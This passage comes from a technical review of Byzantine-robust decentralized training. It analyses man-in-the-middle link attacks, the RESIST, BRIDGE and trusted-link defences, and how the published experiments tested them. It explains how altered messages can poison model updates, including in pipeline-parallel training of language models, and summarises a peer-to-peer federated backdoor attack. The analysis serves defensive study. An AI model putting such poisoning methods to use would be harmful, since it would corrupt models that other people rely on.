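With 50 nodes and 1,200 images at each, the range runs from about 0.029 to 0.004, a factor of seven. The theorem does not determine where in this range a network under a particular attack will fall. Its worst-case guarantee is no better than what a node could achieve alone, so it does not prove that collaborating under attack is worthwhile.

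The rate also assumes that every node draws its data independently from the same distribution, which does not hold for two hospitals that serve different populations. The convergence theorems still apply to these hospitals, with a higher error floor, but the statistical theorems do not. When the data do come from one distribution, the local losses become more similar as $N$ increases, and $C_0$ shrinks towards zero.

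For the guarantee to hold with any positive probability at a fixed accuracy, the number of samples $N$ has to grow roughly with the cube of the number of parameters. A linear classifier for images of 784 pixels and ten classes has 7,840 weights, and the cube of that is about 480 billion. Dividing by 50 nodes, the best case, still leaves nearly ten billion images per node. The theorem is better understood as a statement about how error scales than as a prediction for any particular network.

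### Choosing b

Every node needs a value for $b$ before training starts, and the algorithm does not measure it. Suppose A trims for $b = 1$ and the attacker alters two of its messages, from D and from E, to 1000. A receives 2, 3, 1000 and 1000, discards the 2 and one 1000, and averages the rest with its own value of 1 to get about 335. The lemma fails because there may be no honest value above the remaining false one.

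Guessing too high a value for $b$ is safer but wastes data. Among 50 fully connected nodes, the largest $b$ that robust averaging can withstand is 12, at which each node discards 24 of the 49 values it receives for every parameter in every round. An operator has to decide, without any measurement as a guide, how much accuracy to give up for protection against an attack that may never come.

### A number with 46,822 digits

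The theorems also require $J$ to be large enough for the trimmed-mean rounds to bring the nodes close together between gradient steps. The condition is

$$J \;>\; \frac{\tau M \,\ln\!\big(2M^{3/2}(\sqrt{M}+1)\big)}{-\ln\!\big(1-\beta^{\tau M}\big)} + \tau M + 2, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{4b\,(M-2b+1)}$$

where $\tau$ is the number of filtered graphs.

In the five-node network with $b = 1$, each node loses two of its four incoming links. There are six ways to choose them, so $\tau = 6^5 = 7{,}776$ and $\tau M = 38{,}880$. The smallest guaranteed weight is $\beta = 1/16$. The condition then requires $J$ to exceed about $2.5 \times 10^{46{,}821}$. With $J$ that large, no node would ever take a gradient step. For 50 fully connected nodes, the number of digits in this bound would itself have 156 digits.

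The proof produces this number because it relies on the same filtered graph occurring $M$ times. If that graph satisfies the connectivity condition, $M$ occurrences are enough for at least one node's value to reach every other node. The attacker can influence which graph occurs in each round, but only $\tau$ graphs are possible, so at least one must occur $M$ times within $\tau M$ rounds. By then some node's value has reached all the others with a weight of at least $\beta^{\tau M}$. In the example, this bound is $(1/16)^{38{,}880}$, and it is the only progress the proof counts over those 38,880 rounds.

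A much shorter argument works for a fully connected network. By the lemma, each of the five nodes gives a weight of at least 1/16 to at least three of the five starting values. Any two groups of three out of five share a member, so any two nodes draw at least 1/16 of their new values from the same source. Each round therefore reduces the possible disagreement to at most 15/16 of its previous size. Replacing the paper's factor with this one in the same requirement gives $J = 68$. The argument also holds for every fully connected network with $M \ge 4b + 1$, which averaging requires anyway. For 50 nodes and $b = 1$, any two nodes share at least 46 sources, and $J = 34$ is enough.

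Even 68 rounds is a conservative estimate for five nodes. Whatever the attacker writes, no node's new value can exceed the average of the three highest honest values or fall below the average of the three lowest. The gap between the highest and lowest values therefore shrinks by at least a third in every round, and twelve rounds reduce it to less than 1 per cent of its original size. With $J = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, the gap after each gradient step is at most 0.6 times the previous gap plus 0.4, so it cannot settle above 1, compared with 4 at the start. A smaller step size brings the nodes closer still.

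Fang and colleagues call their bound conservative and treat $J$ as a setting to tune, with values between 2 and 51 in their experiments. The theorem gives no usable value for $J$, but it shows that, for every network that meets the connectivity condition, some finite $J$ works against every attack within the limit, including attacks that change links each round. That result was not obvious for sparse networks, where the overlap argument fails because two nodes may have no neighbour in common.

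### BRIDGE and RedGraf

At $J = 2$, RESIST performs one trimmed mean and one gradient step per block. Two earlier methods, whose proofs concern Byzantine nodes, use the same update. BRIDGE is a family of algorithms that screen incoming models before each gradient step. *The BRIDGE Framework* (Bajwa, 2024) compares four screening rules and the smallest number of neighbours each one requires.

| Variant | Screening rule | Neighbours required | For b = 1 | For b = 4 |
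|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIDGE-T | Trimmed mean | $2b+1$ | 3 | 9 |
| BRIDGE-M | Median of each parameter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BRIDGE-K | Krum: copy the neighbour's model that is closest to its own nearest models | $b+3$ | 4 | 7 |
| BRIDGE-B | Bulyan: select several models with Krum, then trim | $\max(4b,\,3b+2)+1$ | 6 | 17 |

A rule that can run at these numbers is not necessarily safe, as the median row shows. A node with one neighbour takes the median of two values, which is their average, so a single altered message can move the result anywhere. In the five-node network, every rule except Bulyan can run with $b = 1$.

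BRIDGE's theorems cover its trimmed-mean variant. With a step size proportional to $1/t$, the error falls roughly as $(\ln t)/t$ over $t$ rounds. RESIST uses a fixed step size, and its error falls geometrically toward a floor, which is much faster. BRIDGE assumes that the data come from one distribution and that the loss is strongly convex, either everywhere or near the best model, in which case training must start close enough to that model. RESIST's convergence results do not require a single distribution, and its later theorems do not require strong convexity.

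RedGraf, a framework by Kananart Kuwaranancharoen and Shreyas Sundaram, generalizes BRIDGE. According to Fang and colleagues, it uses a fixed step size and converges quickly to a region whose size depends on how far apart the nodes' own best models lie. In the five-node example, these models range from 1 to 5, so the relevant radius is 2. For models with many parameters, however, the trimmed-mean theorem effectively needs the loss to curve about equally in every direction, which is rare. Another RedGraf rule applies three filters in a row, so it withstands only a third as many attacks as RESIST on the same network.

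The older theorems about Byzantine nodes do not carry over to altered links, even though the updates are similar. In the four-node example from earlier, with $b = 1$, trimmed averaging brings three honest nodes to agreement despite one Byzantine node, which is the case BRIDGE addresses. One altered message per node, however, freezes the same network in two halves, although every node runs the same code. BRIDGE's connectivity condition applies to the network that remains after the Byzantine nodes are removed, whereas a link attack keeps all the nodes in place and leaves fewer usable links between them. RESIST therefore needed new proofs, although most of their steps follow earlier work by Nitin Vaidya on Byzantine nodes.

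### Filtering with known trusted links

If some links are known to be safe, a node can use the messages that arrive over them to decide which others to accept, instead of trimming, and so doesn't have to guess $b$. Liu and colleagues do this in the model described earlier, where an attacker may control any number of links outside a trusted set. For each parameter, a node finds the smallest and largest values among its own model and those that arrive over trusted links. It accepts a message from any other link only if every parameter falls within these ranges.

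Suppose the trusted links form a one-way ring from A to B, C, D, E and back to A. Node A trusts its own 1 and E's 5, so it accepts anything from 1 to 5, including the honest 2, 3 and 4, and would reject a forged 1000. Node B trusts only its own 2 and A's 1, so it rejects the honest 3, 4 and 5. Across the network, nodes reject 12 of the 15 honest messages that arrive over ordinary links.

The method then replaces each accepted message from an ordinary link with a weighted average of trusted values. A replaces the 2 with three quarters of its own 1 plus one quarter of E's 5, and the 3 with half of each. A adds up the weight it has given each trusted sender and reports the total to that sender over a protected return channel. The senders use these reports to rescale their contributions so that every node's value counts once in total. Each node also carries a scale factor to track how much weight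 it has collected, a technique called push-sum.

This restores the exact average that RESIST loses. After one round in the example, the five nodes hold 3, 1.64, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.36, and their average, weighted by the scale factors, is still exactly 3. If the attacker changes D's message to A from 4 to 4.9, which A accepts, A moves to 3.05 instead of 3, but the network's weighted average remains 3. The attacker can therefore change how the values mix but not the value they converge to.

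Every value in the average now comes from a trusted link. The ordinary links affect only the weights, which makes these links' usefulness doubtful. An attacker could fill every ordinary message with nonsense that the nodes would reject, so the guarantee must hold even when the ordinary links contribute nothing. A network might do nearly as well by ignoring them and averaging over the trusted links alone, with the same rescaling. The filter helps only as far as accepted messages improve the weights, and in the example most honest messages are not accepted.

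Liu and colleagues study losses that change over time, with nodes that can measure the loss at chosen points but cannot compute its gradient. They judge the algorithm by its dynamic regret, the total excess loss compared with the best model in each round, and prove that the average excess per round tends to zero if the best model does not move too much overall. With a fixed loss, the average excess therefore tends to zero even when the nodes' data differ, which RESIST does not guarantee. However, their proof requires convex losses, while RESIST also covers non-convex ones. The proof also needs the trusted links and their return channels, and an operator who can protect those could often authenticate the remaining links as well.

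### When each message has only one sender

All these methods compare the full models that neighbours send, and these models should be similar. Large language models often do not fit on one device, so some training systems split the model across devices. In pipeline training, each device holds a different group of consecutive layers. During the forward pass, it sends its activations, the intermediate results for the current examples, to the next device. During the backward pass, it sends gradients to the previous device.

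No other device has computed the same activations, so the receiver has nothing to compare its one message with. Trimming even one value from each end would require at least three messages. Devices in the same position of parallel pipelines do not help, because they usually work on different examples, so their activations should differ.

When a model is split across devices, a false message also corrupts the gradient computation, which stays private in RESIST. Suppose the first device multiplies its input by 2 and the second multiplies the result by 3. For an input of 1, the first sends 2 and the second outputs 6. If the target is 6, the error is zero and neither device changes its multiplier. If an attacker replaces the 2 with 1000 in transit, the second device outputs 3000, and the error is 2994. For its own multiplier, it computes a gradient of 2994 × 1000, almost three million. It sends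 a gradient of 2994 × 3, or 8982, back to the first device. Both devices are honest and compute correctly, but the one altered message gives each a badly wrong update.

Lin Lu and colleagues raised the problem for compromised devices in a 2024 position paper, *Exploring the Robustness of Pipeline-Parallelism-Based Decentralized Training*. They showed that a malicious stage could poison the model, and proposed detecting such a stage instead of relying on averaging to limit its effect. One detection method runs each stage on several devices with the same examples and compares the results. Running three copies of a stage lets a majority vote overrule one bad device, but triples the computation. Trimming is still possible when several pipelines train copies of the same model, since the copies of a given layer can be compared. However, trimming acts only after the false activations have distorted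 the gradients, and if the pipelines exchange messages at every stage, one bad message can affect all the layers in its pipeline.

Altered links are simpler to defend against, because a receiver can check an authentication tag without comparing messages from different senders. The check therefore works as well for one activation message as for a whole model. In pipeline training, authentication is the natural defence against a man in the middle, and robust averaging can at best contain the damage within one pipeline.

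## What the experiments tested

Fang and colleagues tested RESIST in the simpler arrangement, where every node trains a full copy of the model and can compare what its neighbours send. In most of their runs, RESIST lost about one percentage point of accuracy or less under attacks that made plain averaging fail. Their theorems cover much stronger attacks than the ones they tested.

### The set-up and the results

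Each experiment uses a random network in which every possible link exists with a fixed probability, usually one half. With 50 nodes, that gives each node about 24 neighbours. The nodes learn to classify images from two standard datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, or 1,200 per node, and the nodes use them to train a linear classifier with a strongly convex loss. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and the nodes train a neural network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. Unless stated otherwise, each node gets a random share of the images, so the nodes have similar data.

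The attacker replaces the whole model sent over an altered link. In the random attack, the replacement consists of numbers drawn between −1 and 0. On CIFAR-10, Fang and colleagues also tried three other replacements: the true model with every sign reversed, a model of all zeros (the constant attack), and the model the sender would have produced by training on randomly shuffled labels (label-flipping).

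| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 88.16% accuracy | 59.24% accuracy |
| Plain averaging, one altered link | Accuracy falls sharply | Accuracy falls sharply |
| RESIST with $b = 1$, attack against no attack | – | About 0.3 points lower |
| RESIST with $b = 4$, attack against no attack | About 0.7 points lower | About 0.6 points lower |
| RESIST with $b = 8$ against $b = 2$, both attacked | About 1.1 points lower | – |
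| RESIST, worst attack type against mildest | – | Up to about 6 points lower |

One altered link among more than a thousand can ruin plain averaging. With equal weights, each round moves the network's mean about 1/1,275 of the way toward the false model. The MNIST runs average ten times between gradient steps, so the mean keeps moving almost 1 per cent of the way with every gradient step.

The attack type mattered more than the number of altered links. Raising that number from $b = 2$ to $b = 4$ lowered accuracy by less than a point for every type, while accuracy differed by up to about six points between types. Sign-flipping and zeros did more harm than random numbers. Fang and colleagues explain that trimming each parameter separately removes unstructured errors more easily than errors aligned with the model.

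More averaging between gradient steps helped up to a point. On CIFAR-10, $J = 3$ and $J = 6$ beat $J = 2$ for the same number of messages, while $J = 9$ learned more slowly but still ended above $J = 2$. Larger networks needed a larger $J$. With 100 nodes on MNIST, training at $J = 11$ began to oscillate after about 7,000 communication rounds, but training at $J = 21$ did not. The choice of screening rule made little difference on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the median did as well as the trimmed mean, but Krum was noticeably worse, probably because it copies one neighbour's model and so loses the benefit of averaging.

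Fang and colleagues do not report how well the nodes would do if each trained alone. When all nodes have similar data, a linear classifier can learn a lot from 1,200 images, so high accuracy under attack does not by itself prove that collaboration still helped.

### Four links or two hundred

In the theorems, $b$ is the number of altered incoming links at each node. In the experiments, it appears to be the total across the whole network. Fang and colleagues write that they draw exactly $b$ links at random. They also set $b$ to a tenth of the number of nodes to keep the ratio of altered links to nodes constant, which works only if $b$ is a total. Elsewhere in the same section, they define $b$ as the limit per node and remark that random selection leaves many nodes below it. This fits either reading but suggests a much heavier attack than $b$ altered links in total.

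If $b$ is a total, the tested attacks were tiny compared with the permitted ones.

| Network | Links | Altered in the test | Allowed by the per-node limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 nodes, half of all links, $b = 1$ | About 1,225 | 1 | 50 |
| 50 nodes, half of all links, $b = 4$ | About 1,225 | 4 | 200 |
| 50 nodes, three quarters of all links, $b = 8$ | About 1,840 | 8 | 400 |
| 100 nodes, half of all links, $b = 10$ | About 4,950 | 10 | 1,000 |
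| 50 nodes, all links, $b = 16$ | 2,450 | 16 | 800, but no theorem applies |

If four links are drawn at random, there is about an 88 per cent chance that they lead to four different nodes. In that case, each of those nodes receives one false model but trims as if it had received four. The other 46 nodes receive no false models but still discard eight honest values for every parameter.

As a rough calculation, suppose the honest values of some parameter are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, each node has 24 neighbours, and every false value lies below all the honest ones. With $b = 4$, the trimmed mean discards the false values but keeps low honest values it would otherwise have dropped. One false value lowers a node's result by about $0.06\sigma$ on average, and four lower it by about $0.31\sigma$. The network's mean therefore falls by about $0.005\sigma$ per round if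 four nodes receive one false value each, and by $0.31\sigma$, about 65 times as much, if every node receives four. Since $\sigma$ is small when the nodes have similar data, most of the experiments would have understated the harm even with 200 altered links.

A separate problem with the last row of the table is that its network does not meet Fang and colleagues' connectivity condition. They say they raised the link probability to one for $b = 16$ to meet it, but $4b + 1$ is 65 and the network has only 50 nodes. An attacker who altered 16 incoming links at every node could freeze two groups of 25 at different values, as in the four-node example. The run altered only 16 links in total, far fewer than this attack would.

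The measured losses are hard to reconcile with so few altered links. If at most four nodes in 50 receive a false model, and each discards it or keeps it only where it lies among honest values, a loss of 0.7 points is larger than expected, and a six-point difference between attack types is much larger. Either the attacker altered more links than the description implies, or some of the differences are chance variation between runs. Fang and colleagues do not mention repeating any run with a new random network, so the figures alone cannot show which explanation is right, though the code could.

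The description of whether the attacker moves between links is also slightly inconsistent. In most passages, the attacker picks its links at the start and keeps them throughout the run. Two others describe each communication round as containing $b$ randomly compromised links, which could mean a fresh draw every round. The first reading is more natural, and it implies that no experiment tested a moving attack, although the theorems allow one. This omission is less serious than the small number of links, because the trimmed mean keeps no record of past rounds and an attacker therefore has no bad reputation to escape by moving.

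More importantly, the experiments did not test an attacker that adapts to the defence. None of the four attacks bases its false values on what the receiver will keep. A strong attacker on a link would set each false value just inside the range that survives trimming and send different values to different receivers, as Byzantine nodes do in the dissensus attack.

### Three points against eight

The hardest RESIST test gives each node only one kind of digit. The first five nodes hold all the zeros, the next five all the ones, and so on. A node that trained alone would learn to label every image as its own digit and score about 10 per cent, so high accuracy here shows that the nodes learned from one another. Fang and colleagues report that RESIST's accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point with two altered links and about 3 with four. The loss was smaller when each node held two digits.

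The experiments compared RESIST with DRSA, a defence designed for Byzantine nodes. DRSA lost about as much, so this test gives no reason to prefer an algorithm designed for altered links. The paper also does not state whether the run without an attack used trimming. If it did not, some of the 3-point loss came from trimming rather than the attack.

Fang and colleagues compare their 3-point loss with the loss of about 8 points that they say *BRIDGE* suffered under Byzantine node attacks with the same kind of split. They attribute the difference to a Byzantine node's ability to corrupt its local dataset, which does the most damage when a few nodes hold an entire class, whereas a link attacker leaves every dataset intact.

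The explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot support it because the number of attacked links and the algorithms also differ. Four Byzantine nodes in the RESIST network would control about 98 outgoing links, 92 of them to honest nodes, whereas the test altered four links. BRIDGE exchanges models once per gradient step, while RESIST ran with ten exchanges.

The explanation also has a problem, because intact data help the rest of the network only if they can get out. As shown earlier, an attacker who rewrites every message from four honest nodes can exactly reproduce the effect of four Byzantine nodes. The advantage of a link attack must therefore come from the links that the attacker leaves alone.

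A controlled experiment would keep the algorithm, network and split of the digits the same and change only the attack. The table assumes four chosen nodes and $b = 4$.

| Condition | Altered links into the other 46 nodes | Do the four nodes' data reach the others? |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, same trimming | 0 | Yes |
| The four nodes are Byzantine | About 92 | No |
| The four nodes are honest, but the attacker alters all they send | About 92 | No |
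| Each receiver has as many altered links as before, from randomly chosen senders | About 92 | Yes, over most of their links |
| Four altered links, as in the RESIST test | About 4 | Yes |

The second and third conditions must give the same accuracy at the 46 nodes, so comparing them checks the software. Each receiver gets the same number of false messages in the third and fourth conditions, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the value of the data that still get through. The difference between the fourth and fifth measures the effect of the number of altered links. If Fang and colleagues are right, the fourth condition should lose clearly less accuracy than the third.

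The experiment should measure accuracy separately for each digit, because the loss could be concentrated in one. If the four chosen nodes all hold zeros, only one source of zeros remains, and trimming for $b = 4$ may discard its contribution to the parameters that matter most for that digit. Losing a digit completely would lower overall accuracy by about 10 points. The placement of the four nodes therefore matters as much as their number, so a fair test would repeat every condition over many random placements.

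### Simulations with trusted links

The simulations of Liu and colleagues come closer to a moving attack. Each of the 50 nodes is linked to every other, which gives 2,450 links. In each of five rounds, every link is independently trusted with probability 0.2, adversarial with probability 0.03 and otherwise honest but not trusted. This five-round pattern then repeats. The attacker alters about 74 links per round, or one or two per node, and these links change from round to round. Each model consists of four numbers, and the nodes jointly follow a target that moves more and more slowly.

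Liu and colleagues' two algorithms brought the nodes into agreement, and the average excess loss per round kept falling. Two existing algorithms with no defence did not achieve this. An adapted version of RDO-T, a defence built for Byzantine nodes, also failed and never reached the required level of loss. In the MNIST test, DRSA, another defence built for Byzantine nodes, performed about as well as RESIST. The results probably differ because Liu and colleagues' nodes have different losses and their measure penalizes any lasting error, so a method that agrees on an unevenly weighted average does badly. The MNIST test measures classification accuracy, which can stay high even when the weights are somewhat uneven.

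The false messages in these simulations were random noise with a standard deviation of 5, and the nodes' starting values were within 2 of zero. By a rough calculation, a false message had less than a 1 in 200 chance of passing the trusted-range filter in the first round, and the chance fell as the nodes approached agreement. The simulations therefore show that the filter keeps out noise, but they hardly test an attacker who writes plausible values. Under the theorem, the attacker could also alter every untrusted link, about 1,960 per round here, but the simulations altered far fewer.

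A second set of simulations tested whether ordinary links are useful, given that all the values in the average come from trusted links. Ten nodes form two groups of five, with trusted links inside each group. A single trusted connection joins the groups once every 20 rounds. The attacker permanently controls ten of the one-way links between the groups, and the rest are honest but not trusted. Liu and colleagues compared their two algorithms with versions that use only the trusted links. One algorithm estimates the gradient by measuring the loss along one random direction, and the other measures it along every coordinate. The table shows how many rounds each algorithm and each trusted-only version took to bring the average excess loss to 1 or less and keep it there, averaged over ten runs.

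| Trusted connection between the groups | Gradient estimate | Using ordinary links too | Trusted links only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 20 rounds | One random direction | 3,877 | 6,574 |
| Every 20 rounds | Every coordinate | 2,678 | 6,479 |
| At growing intervals | One random direction | 58,687 | 170,497 |
| At growing intervals | Every coordinate | 22,991 | 170,233 |

Ordinary links saved many rounds, especially when trusted contact was rare. The method worked even with the growing intervals, which break the theorem's assumptions. But Liu and colleagues designed this network after finding only modest gains in the random one, so it shows how much ordinary links can help in a favourable case. An attacker might reduce the number of rounds saved by using its ten links to send values inside the trusted range.

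The 2023 paper *A resilient distributed optimization algorithm based on consensus of multi-agent system* also simulated link attacks. The nodes reached the optimum of the original problem, a better result than the paper's theorem guarantees. The algorithm converged faster than a rival method and needed a less densely connected network. The simulations do not show that the nodes would reach this optimum under every attack the theorem allows, so the proven guarantee remains weaker than the simulated result.

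### Interference without alteration

Dropping messages in the federated-learning experiment described earlier did more measured damage than altering them did in the RESIST tests. This may be largely because the federated-learning attacker chose its targets carefully, while the RESIST attacker chose them at random.

Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, combined the two kinds of attacker in a network without a server. Compromised nodes plant a hidden fault, much as in the white-square attack described earlier. In networks of 60 nodes, compromising three well-connected nodes (5 per cent) was enough for the attack to succeed. The attack worked better when the attacker also caused network failures that stopped some honest updates from arriving. This is to be expected with averaging, since a node that misses honest models gives more weight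 to the false ones.

Peers in Syros and colleagues' system also publish their updates through a protocol called GossipSub, in which other peers forward the packets, rather than over the direct connections usually assumed. If nothing authenticates the updates, a compromised peer could alter messages between two honest ones, making it both a Byzantine node and a man in the middle. The experiments did not test this, because the compromised peers falsify only their own updates.

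All of these results come from simulations or controlled tests. Fang and colleagues motivate the threat with a survey of man-in-the-middle attacks on communication networks rather than an attack on an actual training run. The attackers in the DigiNotar case wanted private messages, not model parameters.

An absence of public reports would be weak evidence that nobody has tried. Without authentication, a training run keeps no sign that a message was changed in transit. A crude attack lowers accuracy, but the operators may blame the learning rate or a bad batch of data. They may not notice a subtle attack at all. To find out afterwards, they would have to compare logs from both ends of each link, which is possible only if both ends kept at least a short fingerprint of every model. If the nodes authenticate their messages, failed checks would leave a record, although a faulty network card can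 also cause them.
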